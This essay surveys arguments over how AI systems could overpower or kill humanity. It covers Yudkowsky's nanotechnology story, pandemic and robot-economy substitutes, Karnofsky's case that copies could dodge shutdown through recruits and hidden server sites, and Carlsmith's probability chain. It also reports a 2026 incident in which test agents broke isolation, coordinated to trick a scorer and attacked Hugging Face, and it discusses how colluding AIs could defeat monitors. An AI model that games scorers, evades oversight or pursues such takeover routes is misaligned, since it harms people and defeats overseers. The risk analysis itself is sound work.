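A few weeks later, in *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents of biology*, titotal (2023) disputed one of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting artificial machines to outdo living cells. For about fifteen years Yudkowsky had been saying that proteins are held together by weak van der Waals forces, which he compared to static cling, whereas designed machines could use the much stronger covalent bonds found in diamond. titotal replied that proteins are full of covalent bonds, including every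 bond along the basic chain. By titotal's rough count, about 90% of the bonds in one common folded form are covalent and the rest are hydrogen bonds, which are weaker than covalent bonds but generally stronger than van der Waals forces.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the strong bonds didn't matter, because a structure fails at its weakest joint. Steel beams held together with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape, and flesh likewise tears where the forces are weak. He admitted that bone doesn't fit this account, since its bonds are individually about as strong as diamond's and its weakness comes more from irregularities and fault lines. Another commenter pointed out that diamond is brittle and that bone absorbs more energy before breaking. Yudkowsky said he hadn't expected that, and that it might change which metaphors he thought valid.

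The argument was about whether a popular explanation is accurate, and it has little bearing on what an AI could build. One commenter agreed with Yudkowsky about the bonds but still thought nanotechnology would need a large effort with many intermediate steps, more than an AI on the run could manage. Someone else could find his explanation of proteins misleading and still agree with his view of nanotechnology. titotal's survey of the research matters more to the scenario because it covers how far anyone has got in building the machines.

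*Contra EY* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin* on LessWrong, objects instead that the scenario has an AI perfecting an entirely new technology without trial and error. The post allows that the AI might be far more intelligent than all of humanity put together. But until the new machines exist, the AI depends on people to carry out its experiments, and thinking faster doesn't speed up their work.

The post's evidence is a list of how long inventions have taken. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna had a first batch of Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, but both built on decades of earlier work. For technologies that started from almost nothing, the post counts 27 years from the Wright brothers' first efforts to a mass-produced aeroplane, 40 from Einstein's paper on relativity to the atomic bomb, and 36 from the first synthetic messenger RNA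 to a mass-produced vaccine. It concludes that an AI would need decades too.

These figures depend heavily on which events mark the start and end of each interval. Chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the bomb followed in less than seven years. Factories built thousands of warplanes during the First World War, well before the 27 years ended. The intervals also include long periods when nobody funded the work. The list supports the more modest point that new machines usually fail at first and that finding out why takes time in the physical world, but it doesn't support a minimum of thirty years.

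Yudkowsky's example of what intelligence can do without experiments is AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Critics used to ask how he knew that even a superintelligence could solve that problem, and he notes that they ask less often now. *Contra EY* answers that the program gave a single stable shape for each protein and couldn't handle complexes of several proteins. Since 2024, DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 has been able to predict many such complexes, but designing a working factory out of molecules is still much harder than predicting a molecule's shape.

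*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* argues only that no one, superintelligent or not, would get self-copying nanobots right the first time. The post takes no position on whether such nanobots are possible. It also accepts, with reservations, that there may be easier ways to kill almost everyone, such as pandemics or nuclear war.

### What a refutation would leave standing

If the critics are right that no AI could build molecular machines in time to use them against humanity, the wider claim that AI could kill humanity loses only the probability that this route added. People who accept the critics' argument can therefore still reasonably disagree about whether it matters, depending on whether they thought there were other routes.

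Unlike the argument about diamond, the argument about trial and error applies to any technology that the AI would have to invent, so it may also make some of the other routes less likely. It doesn't apply to a weapon that already works, which is a large part of the appeal of the existing-means argument. An advocate can replace the nanobots with a pandemic without having to discuss chemistry.

### The proposal to use pandemics instead

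Under titotal's post, one commenter suggested that Yudkowsky replace the nanotechnology scenario with a more ordinary one. In the commenter's experience, talk about the strength of materials seemed to confuse people or put them off. The commenter had done better with the idea of an AI developing new pandemic viruses in quick succession. Listeners had taken the danger seriously and apparently changed their priorities. The commenter thought that ten pandemics a month would make the point without going much beyond existing biology, but added that any specific scenario is "overly conjunctive" and only one option among many.

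Yudkowsky rejected pandemics as a replacement for nanotechnology. He wrote that they "aren't a locally valid substitute step in my own larger argument", because a superintelligent AI needs its own manufacturing base before it makes sense to kill the people who keep its computers running. A pandemic would kill those people without replacing their labor. He wanted a step involving something that could grow new industry by itself. His example was algae, which he described as solar-powered, self-replicating factories a micron across. An AI that could repurpose algae might use them to build enough computing hardware to keep itself running after the humans were dead.

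The nanomachines in his story kill everyone and also replace the human labour on which the AI depends. A reader can easily miss the second role because the story seems to be about the killing. As a weapon, a pandemic seems to be a fair substitute for diamondoid bacteria, and a more believable one, but it would leave the AI with nobody to run the power stations.

He also worried that his audience would start to imagine "Hollywood movie plots about defeating pandemics" and hunting down the AI in its hiding place. They would miss that the story was only a lower bound, and that in real life everyone would just fall over dead. But he also said that the argument could possibly be made, and perhaps should be, without going beyond biology to diamond nanotechnology.

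A second commenter disagreed about what persuades audiences. When sceptics demanded a concrete example, the commenter had sometimes described a pandemic combined with a drug that suppresses the disease without curing it. By controlling the supply, the AI could force a small group of chosen survivors to maintain its hardware and build it a new industrial base while everyone else died. Listeners had so far seemed to find this more convincing and less like science fiction than nanotechnology. In the commenter's experience, people more readily accepted that humans might lose a fight that resembles a film than anything involving nanotechnology. The commenter also thought it unwise to lead with an example that takes sides in a fierce dispute about future technology.

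That report is based on fewer than ten people, as the commenter said. Nobody compared the two versions on similar audiences, and the same person told the stories and judged the reactions. Still, the second commenter's guess about what persuades people is at least as good as Yudkowsky's, since Yudkowsky offered no evidence about how listeners respond.

### Other routes, and who does the work in them

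The first commenter agreed that the AI would have to keep its infrastructure running but thought there were other ways to do it, and listed four. The table shows them alongside the routes already described.

| Route | What kills people | What replaces their labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Molecular machines | The machines | The same machines |
| Pandemics alone | Disease | Nothing |
| Disease and a rationed drug | Disease | Captive survivors, until they have built something else |
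| Nearly self-sustaining power supplies and data centres | Disease | Those installations at first, then whatever the AI builds |
| Seized robots | The robots | The same robots |
| Backup copies and a self-spreading organism | The organism | Some kind of restart after the humans are gone |
| Recruited humans | The recruits, with weapons the AI supplies | The recruits, then new infrastructure |

The commenter called the route with backup copies "definitely less solid", and it leaves the restart almost entirely unexplained. In the routes with self-sustaining data centres and seized robots, the AI could manipulate people into building what it needs or wait for them to build it for their own reasons.

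An AI that depends on human captives or recruits can't kill them, so humanity survives for as long as the AI needs their help. To kill everyone, it would still need machines that can take over from the last workers. Using human helpers may be a very plausible way for an AI to gain control of the world, but causing extinction this way takes one more step than it first appears to.

Replacing one exotic mechanism with two familiar ones, one for each job, can also make the story less probable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI could have molecular machines that do both jobs. Someone replaces them with a disease that has a 30% chance of killing enough people and robots that have a 30% chance of being able to take over. If those are independent, the chance of both is 9%, so the new story is slightly less probable even though it sounds more down to earth. Keeping the old route and adding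 the new one raises the chance to about 18% if the two routes are independent. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters whether a route is replaced or added. leplen's advice to leave nanotechnology out of the presentation is a replacement, while the commenter's list for Yudkowsky is mostly an addition.

### Whether robots could replace human industry

A third participant in the LessWrong thread gave the shortest version of the ordinary story, in which several engineered pandemics a month would kill people and conventional robots would keep the AI running, if the AI were somewhat better than present systems at planning and controlling machinery. The reply appears to be Yudkowsky's, since it returns to his algae. It was a flat assertion that existing robots under a moderately smart AI could not rebuild a collapsed world economy, though "one well-directed algae cell could".

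The commenter answered that an AI that had killed everybody could abandon the large part of the economy that supplies people with food, housing, healthcare, transport and entertainment. It would only have to keep its own computers running long enough to set up a self-sustaining cycle of production. The commenter admitted not knowing how fast data centre hardware wears out, how long power plants can run with little attention, or how many usable chips exist. Specialised chips would be harder to replace than general-purpose ones, and an AI without access to its own code might have trouble moving to other machines.

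Then someone, again apparently Yudkowsky, conceded that he rather expected a superintelligence, as opposed to a moderately smart system, to be able to get existing robots to rebuild an economy. The commenter took this to mean that they agreed. They nearly did, but they differed over how intelligent the AI would have to be. The commenter thought a system a few generations on, a "GPT-7", might be enough with the help of current work in robotics.

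If the concession is his, then nanotechnology is illustrative even for the second job, as long as the AI is intelligent enough. But the story without nanobots depends more on the AI's intelligence, so it replaces one uncertain requirement with another. It is no more believable to someone who doubts both nanotechnology and an AI's ability to run a planet's industry with existing robots.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a scenario without nanotechnology, so the AI has to take over a country and build a robot economy there. According to the post, molecular machines would let an AI hide its preparations, kill everyone at the same moment, operate without people, and be ready within weeks. They would also give it better computers than any chip. Robots could also let the AI operate without people, but the post concedes that they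 would struggle to provide most of the other advantages. A robot economy is hard to hide while it grows, and the AI would meanwhile be running in a few data centres, which people could bomb, sabotage or cut off from electricity. Rival AIs would have time to catch up and perhaps take over countries of their own.

The post guesses that building the robot economy might take around a year and names chip factories as the main difficulty. *Contra EY* predicts at least thirty years before an AI could comfortably rely on robots for its supplies. Neither figure is calculated, but *Contra EY* describes the steps in between in much more detail. Making even a pencil takes loggers, miners, railways, ships and power stations, and tens of millions of people in all. The post also quotes a commenter called anonymousaisafety on why an AI couldn't simply hack a factory. Automated factories make one particular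 set of products, and someone has to physically adjust the machines before they can make anything else. People also bring in the raw materials and test the results. A chip takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks to pass through an existing plant.

Some of the other objections in *Contra EY* depend on the state of robotics in 2022. The post says that Boston Dynamics' robots followed pre-programmed routines, that its dog-like model ran for 90 minutes on a battery, and that there were far too few of them to take over the world's supply chains. These objections don't apply to an AI that waits until companies have put capable robots into most workplaces and homes.

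If the AI waits while people build robots for profit, it has no secret economy to hide, and the delay gives nobody a reason to be suspicious. This changes what a critic has to argue, because the added condition becomes an ordinary forecast of when machines will be able to mine, manufacture, repair and generate power without people. An AI might not have to wait for all of that, because solar panels last for decades and a world without people would hold many spare chips. A few robots able to salvage and repair this equipment could keep a small system running while it slowly rebuilt. They would have to be good at it from the start, since the electricity grid would probably fail soon after the people who run it died.

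But the AI would have to stay hostile, undetected and in operation throughout the wait. During that time its developers might discover its goals, retrain it or replace it. They would have almost no chance to do so if everything happened within a week of the AI becoming capable. Both scenarios require that nobody switches the AI off in time, but the one without nanotechnology depends more on this condition because it may have to hold for years.

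A fully independent robot industry, the proposed replacement for nanotechnology, is also partly exotic by the usual test of whether anyone has shown that the technology works. Robots, mines, power plants and chip factories all exist, but nobody has ever run them as a complete economy without people. Unlike with molecular machines, engineers can point to working examples of many of the parts and make some estimate of what is missing.

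All of this assumes that the AI wants to outlive humanity. *Contra EY* separately considers an AI that doesn't care whether it survives, for which the second job disappears and a pandemic becomes an adequate substitute. The post divides the possibilities, which include an engineered virus and a false alarm that provokes a nuclear war, into two kinds. Some are things that humans could already do, so an AI would at worst make them somewhat more likely. The rest would need decades of trial and error. The argument about the first kind depends heavily on the increase in likelihood being small, but the fact that humans could start a nuclear war today doesn't tell us how much an AI that was trying to start one would add to the risk.

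An AI that cares about surviving might also overestimate its robots and kill the people it depends on. *Contra EY* asks how smart such an AI could really be, which is a fair reply to a story about a superintelligence but less fair for weaker systems. Yudkowsky's requirement of a manufacturing base is a condition on when a competent AI with plans for the future would choose to attack, not on whether it is physically possible for people to die.

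## Karnofsky's argument that human-level AI could win by known means

Yudkowsky's hostile AI is far more intelligent than any human. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AIs no more capable than skilled people could also overpower humanity, because there would be so many of them. He makes this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes.

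Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Defeat requires less than extinction, since AIs that kept people as enslaved workers would also have won.

He takes the motive for granted. Readers are to suppose that, for some weird reason, people keep building AIs that "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity", and then ask what would happen. In symbols,

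P(AIs defeat humanity) = P(they try together) × P(they succeed, given that they try together),

and the post is about the second factor. Karnofsky thinks a high value there should worry people before anyone has analysed the first, because very few things on Earth could end civilisation if they tried.

### From one system to 300 million

Karnofsky takes his numbers from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra known as "biological anchors", which uses comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing a human-level AI would need. He imagines that around 2036 a developer trains a single system that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Two figures then matter, both in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic that a chip performs:

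- Training the system takes 10^30 FLOP.
- Running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second.

The computing power that trained the system could therefore run one copy for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Equivalently, it could run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky points out that this number is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

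Both of Karnofsky's figures differ from Cotra's central estimates in ways that raise the number of copies. He assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the compute she estimates, and his training run is ten times larger than the one she expected developers to be able to afford in 2036. With her estimate for running a copy and his training run, there would be 30 million copies. But Karnofsky notes that her central assumptions together would give more than 300 million, because they put human-level AI later, after a much larger training run. The number of copies depends only on the ratio of training compute to running compute, so if human-level AI turns out to need little compute to train, its developer will have fewer copies at the start.

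Karnofsky treats the 300 million copies as a starting point. They could earn money as programmers, scientists or traders, use it to rent more hardware, and look for ways to run more copies on the same chips. They might soon number in the billions and have an economy at least as large as the human one. One reader asked how a company that had spent its whole budget on training would pay to run anything. Karnofsky appears to have replied that investors who had paid for a speculative project would surely pay as much again once it had worked.

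Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. The comparison makes the danger of an enemy without bodies easy to grasp, but it leaves out the AIs' main weakness, which is that they would be running on computers that belong to their opponents.

### Staying switched on

Karnofsky agrees that the off switch would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects a large population of them to find a way around it. An appendix describes how this might happen in two kinds of world.

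In one scenario, people create enormous numbers of AIs because it is profitable, and use them throughout the economy, perhaps even to operate vehicles and military drones. The AIs mostly behave while they wait for a good opportunity, as people do before a revolution. Most of the servers are in a few places that humans could attack, so the AIs need what he calls a headquarters, property where they can safely run servers and factories. They might recruit people through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later, and have these recruits buy the property in their own names. They might take over a company's servers while appearing to work hard for the company. If they already operated enough military equipment, they could defend some territory or make a deal with a government.

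The headquarters would then grow until states hesitated to attack it, as they now hesitate to attack many small countries. From there the AIs could build overwhelming quantities of military equipment, disable other people's computers and machines, or develop very powerful weapons.

In the other world, people restrict human-level AI to a tiny share of the available computers. Karnofsky thinks this could be more dangerous, because any AI that escaped would have plenty of hardware to run on and little competition for it. A single AI could copy itself, recruit a few people to rent servers, and keep growing while looking like an ordinary trading business.

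Karnofsky offers these as examples, and he could drop several of them and still hold his conclusion. If governments made it impossible to rent servers anonymously, for instance, the AIs might still hide inside a company. But his conclusion does require at least one route that makes the AIs safe from shutdown. Nearly all the routes depend on humans overlooking what is happening or understanding it too late, so good monitoring could defeat many of them at once.

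Karnofsky's argument therefore doesn't depend on superhuman intelligence or any particular technology. It still assumes that the AIs have human-level skill at a very wide range of work, rival humanity in number, share a purpose and are safe from shutdown. He includes weapons research among the ways they could win, so the post isn't purely an argument about existing means, but the AIs wouldn't need new weapons if existing equipment and sabotage were enough.

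### What a critic said in 2022

Later that year, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that takeover scenarios by Karnofsky, Cotra and Yudkowsky treated practical obstacles superficially. The critic doubted that adding more minds would speed up research much. Scientists publish over a hundred times as many papers a year as they did about seventy years ago, yet progress has not clearly accelerated. A commenter replied that in many industries performance improves predictably with investment, and that a society of AIs would exchange ideas much faster than a society of humans. Even if the critic is right, the objection weakens Karnofsky's argument less than Cotra's or Yudkowsky's. His scenario starts with 300 million copies, and slow research would only weaken the feedback that turns them into billions.

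On weapons, the critic objected, much as *Contra EY* does, that new technology takes years of trial and error. Even the F-35 fighter, the critic noted, took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production. The commenter answered that sufficiently intelligent planners need far fewer experiments, and that an AI would need only one of many possible technologies to be quick to develop.

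That is a reasonable defence of Yudkowsky, but Karnofsky can't use it, because his AIs are only as clever as people. They would presumably need about as much trial and error as human engineers. Having more of them would allow more projects at once, but wouldn't make a test flight shorter. His best answer is that they could make or seize more of the weapons that already exist, but then his argument depends on how quickly they could get control of factories and armies.

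The critic also doubted that an AI could command human followers, arguing that Napoleon and Hitler relied on personal presence and that an AI using a human front man would be at his mercy. The critic added that governments could freeze the AI's money and blockade any territory it held. The commenter pointed to people who have ruled through figureheads, and expected AIs to learn social skills from reading the internet and talking with millions of people.

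AIs now talk with people on that scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the number of people using OpenAI's products at around one billion. This doesn't prove that AIs could inspire an army, but Karnofsky's recruits mostly have to rent servers and sign contracts, which people will do for money. The point about a blockade is harder to answer. A headquarters that depended on imported chips could not hold out for long, so the AIs would have to deter a blockade with weapons or stay hidden in several places.

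### How many copies a developer could run

Karnofsky's training run is still far beyond any developer's means. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format commonly used for training, so that many would need about 18 years at full speed to perform 10^30 FLOP. But OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Two more years of such growth would cut the time to a little over a year by the end of 2027, long before 2036.

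The number of copies that existing hardware could run is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, published in October 2025, gives a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate combines methods that start from the roughly 19 trillion tokens (short pieces of words) that OpenAI's models process each day. One method compares this with the speed of human thought. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's output equals that of 80 million workers. Another method uses software tasks that both people and AIs have done. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to match a day of human work, which gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

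These count as workers only for tasks the AI can do. Seven million is also about 0.14% of the world's working-age population, far below Karnofsky's 5 to 10%, but more than twice the size of the US armed forces.

| Estimate | What it covers | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Human-level copies, using the computing from a training run around 2036 | 300 million for a year |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's hardware, judged by tokens | 7 million |
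| Epoch AI, October 2025 | The same hardware, divided by the brain's estimated 10^15 FLOP per second | 100,000 |
| Mint, September 2026 | Agents at work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform | 30,000 |

The brain-based estimate is closest to Karnofsky's own method. With his lower figure of 10^14 for the compute needed to run the AI, it would come to about a million.

Forecasts for the near future are higher. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human speed on 6% of its computing power. That is equivalent to 50 million at human speed, or over 800 million if the company used all its computing power. The forecast assumes large gains in efficiency, but it shows that Karnofsky's 300 million isn't far from what other forecasters expect.

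AIs now often do better on hard problems when they use more computing on each one, so the first system to match top experts may be too expensive to run in such large numbers. A rough calculation on LessWrong put the initial number at the equivalent of only about 20,000 experts, assuming that the system would cost ten times as much as the people it replaced and that a developer could spend $15 million an hour on computing. Its author expected costs to fall quickly, perhaps allowing a million within a year. The expense may therefore only delay Karnofsky's scenario, but the delay would come at the beginning, when humans would have the best chance to notice that something was wrong.

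His assumption about skill is not yet true either. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, and worked fully autonomously in none of the areas measured. A developer can already run many useful agents, but these agents can't yet replace a human in every remote job.

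### Whether they would act together

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs in his argument share a common purpose. Without one, their numbers would not make them dangerous. Right-handed people outnumber left-handed people by about nine to one and could defeat them, but nobody worries about this because right-handed people have no common purpose.

Removing superintelligence from the story adds a burden of its own, because millions of systems must want compatible things, trust one another and choose the same moment to act. A single superintelligent AI would have little or none of this problem. When someone objects that rival companies and governments would have their own AIs, Karnofsky replies that a balance of power won't help if the AIs are willing to coordinate against humans. That is true, but it assumes the AIs would be willing to coordinate, which is what the objection questions.

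Readers of the post raised this too. One suggested that even a small difference in goals might make powerful AIs compete, which could give humans time to react. Another asked why AIs built for different purposes wouldn't have goals as varied as people's. A reply, again apparently from Karnofsky, said the answer was unclear, but that there was at least a reasonably high probability that AIs trained in very similar ways would share many goals or find one another easier to deal with than humans.

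Shared training matters because the number of AIs alone can make the scenario seem more or less probable than it is. Suppose 10,000 AIs know of a plan, and each has one chance in 1,000 of telling a human. If those chances are independent, the probability that every AI keeps quiet is about 1 in 22,000. If the AIs are copies that all decide alike, it is 999 in 1,000. Fighting requires less agreement among the AIs than secrecy does, because an uprising can succeed even if many of them stay out of it, while one informer may be enough to expose a plan. Karnofsky's other scenario, in which a single escaped AI copies itself, largely avoids this difficulty because all the AIs come from the same one.

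An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about how AIs coordinate. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated during a test of their hacking ability, but they communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that the agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

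OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks, and the agents aimed to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. One agent handed out about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Others risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the group.

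This is strong evidence that separate AIs can organise themselves without human instruction, but much weaker evidence for the kind of common purpose that Karnofsky assumes. The agents had the same goal because they were taking the same test, so their reason to cooperate would end with it. AIs working for rival companies would need a shared aim that outlasted their separate jobs. Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that these agents aimed to overthrow anyone.

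The 700 were also among tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, most of which never appeared on the message board. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, according to the version of the report on LessWrong. The other 500 on the board should not be counted as refusing, because nearly all the agents using the board at the height of the attack were involved, and many of the rest were active at other times.

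The investigators' findings are limited because they spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

Cotra, whose earlier report supplied Karnofsky's numbers, was one of the investigators. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She can imagine agents keeping a hidden operation running inside an AI company, bringing newer models into it, and weakening the company's security as the company hands them more of its work. Governments and armies might by then depend on those systems. Her scenario resembles Karnofsky's example of AIs that pretend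 to work for a company while using its servers for themselves. Unlike his argument, it relies on the AIs becoming more capable along the way.

A commenter asked how such a takeover would work and doubted that most of the possible mechanisms could be ready in six months. Another took Cotra to mean that only the hidden operation might be possible by then. That is the better reading, and it leaves several steps between the operation and control of the world. The "50%" measures how alarming the agents' behaviour was and can't be used as a probability. Cotra acknowledges that these agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people, though she thinks they easily could have.

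AIs coordinating in secret would have to get past monitoring systems like Anthropic's. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), reports that the company screens every action its agents take on its main internal platform and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and Mint reports that about 50 of these reach a human. People can supervise so many agents only by relying on automated checks. If AIs ran those checks and shared the agents' purpose, the checks would not stop the coordination.

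### Amodei's case without a single story

Karnofsky assumes a motive and tries to show that the AIs would win. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also wants an argument that depends on fewer specific assumptions, but he writes little about whether AIs could win and much more about why they might try.

Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he compares to 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, because it could control existing robots, speed up robotics research or work through people it had never met. Unlike Karnofsky's argument, his assumes superhuman ability, so a reader who doubts that AIs will become so capable has less reason to accept it than Karnofsky's.

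Amodei rejects the claim that training will inevitably make AIs seek power, because he thinks it hides many assumptions, including that an AI will pursue one narrow goal with perfect consistency. His more moderate version is that AIs already behave strangely for many reasons, and that as they become more capable, some of that behaviour may be both persistent and destructive. He writes that "we don't need a specific narrow story for how it happens" and gives several possibilities. An AI might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that humans deserve to die for how they treat animals, or come to believe that it is playing a video game in which it must eliminate the other players.

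These motives are alternatives, so the argument still holds if any one of them turns out to be silly. But it does require several conditions to hold together, since Amodei names intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability as the dangerous combination. Better control over what AIs want would weaken every story on his list. He regards such control as achievable and calls the odds of overcoming the risks good.

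The varied motives Amodei describes don't fit easily with Karnofsky's united population of AIs. More ways for an AI to go wrong make it more likely that some AI will, but an AI that thinks it is in a video game has no obvious reason to help one that is angry about farming. Amodei answers that companies train their AIs in similar ways, perhaps from only a few underlying models, so many of them may go wrong in the same way at the same time. He adds that a small minority might be enough if it had weapons that are much easier to use than to defend against. In that case millions of AIs wouldn't need to agree, but the outcome would depend on what such weapons can do.

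## Chains of premises and lists of routes: Carlsmith, Soares and Sotala

Karnofsky split the risk in two, asking whether AIs would try to defeat humanity and whether they would succeed, and argued only about the second. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, splits it into six steps and estimates all of them. Joseph Carlsmith was then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The AIs that worry him can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. He asks how likely it is that all of the following will be true by 2070:

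1. People can build such systems at a price they can afford.
2. They have strong incentives to do so.
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
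6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, which means roughly that it destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth.

Carlsmith estimates each premise on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true, which is what makes it legitimate to multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

The same numbers give the probability that each premise is the first to fail. For the third premise, this is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60, or about 31%.

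| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Probability that the chain first breaks here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. People can build the systems | 65% | 35.0% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 13.0% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 31.2% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.3% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 8.1% |
| 6. An existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.3% |
| No break | | 5.1% |

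Carlsmith doesn't claim much precision. The product of his premises ranges from about 1% with low guesses to about 40% with high ones, and his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%.

### Where weapons enter the chain

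How AIs might overpower people matters mainly to the fifth premise. By Carlsmith's numbers, there is only an 8.1% chance that AIs do enormous damage but fail to disempower humanity. Proof that existing weapons made success certain would raise the fifth premise from 0.40 to 1 and the product to 0.128, or about 13%. The other 87% of futures would not change, because in nearly all of them nobody builds the dangerous systems or the systems never go badly wrong.

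Even 13% is more than an argument about weapons could justify, because much of Carlsmith's doubt about the fifth premise is about whether people would respond in time. A trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than losing control of the planet, and he thinks the world might respond effectively after a disaster of that size. Proof that a weapon can kill everyone doesn't show that people would let an AI they already feared get hold of it.

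But weapons have some bearing on the other premises too. AIs need some means to cause a trillion dollars of damage, so an existing-means argument might raise the probability of the fourth premise. If it raised both the fourth and the fifth to 1, the product would be about 20%. It could also raise the probability of the first, because if ordinary means are enough, less capable systems are dangerous, and people will probably be able to build those sooner. Karnofsky's argument about human-level AIs works partly in this way. Getting a figure well above 20%, though, requires an argument about timing, incentives or how hard it is to make AI safe, and weapons have little bearing on the last two.

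The fifth premise, like defeat in Karnofsky's sense, doesn't require extinction. Showing that some people would survive any attack doesn't refute the premise, since the survivors might have no power.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks nobody should estimate probabilities by multiplying stages. His standard example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, Silver listed six stages in August 2015 that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best an even chance at each, so the total was at most about 2%. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

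The entry concedes that a low estimate in August may have been reasonable. The more likely mistake was to give a candidate who had already got through four stages only an even chance at the fifth and again at the sixth. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, complain that Silver later blamed his failure on politics and the difficulty of the analysis without explaining why the model itself was flawed. But Silver could have reached a low number without multiplying stages. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he wrote a few months after the forecast that Trump's chances were above zero but considerably below 20%. A single nomination can't show how much of the error came from multiplying.

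Yudkowsky, quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), describes three problems with estimating an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. Forecasters use the probability each stage seems to have today instead of its probability given that all the earlier stages have happened. They forget that other routes to the outcome may skip some of the stages. And people prefer middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

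A made-up example shows how large the first error can be. Suppose there are six stages and two equally likely kinds of world. In a favourable world each stage has a 90% chance, and in an unfavourable one each has a 10% chance. Seen from the start, every stage has a probability of 0.5, and someone who multiplies six of those gets 1.6%. The right answer is

0.5 × 0.9^6 + 0.5 × 0.1^6 ≈ 0.27.

If the first stage happens, the world is probably a favourable one, so the probability of the second rises to 0.82. The third is then 0.89, and the rest are very close to 0.90. Multiplying 0.5 by these five probabilities also gives 27%, so the chain gives the right answer if the forecaster can work out what each success would imply about the world.

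Yudkowsky adds that people find this hard even when they know they should do it. Imagining that Trump has won four stages changes a forecaster's mind much less than watching him do it. The conditional estimate for a late stage may have to be 90% or more, and readers wary of overconfidence will be reluctant to write that down. According to the entry, people who know about the conjunction fallacy may find a long chain especially persuasive.

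Yudkowsky had called one of Jeff Kaufman's posts an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy, and Kaufman replied. The post estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman answers that he did use conditional probabilities and had said so in a footnote. He says he left out other routes because he thought them far less likely than the main one, and he put revival of the frozen body itself at under 0.1%. He also says he wasn't looking for reasons to say no, since he had chosen a threshold beforehand and would have signed up if his estimate had exceeded it.

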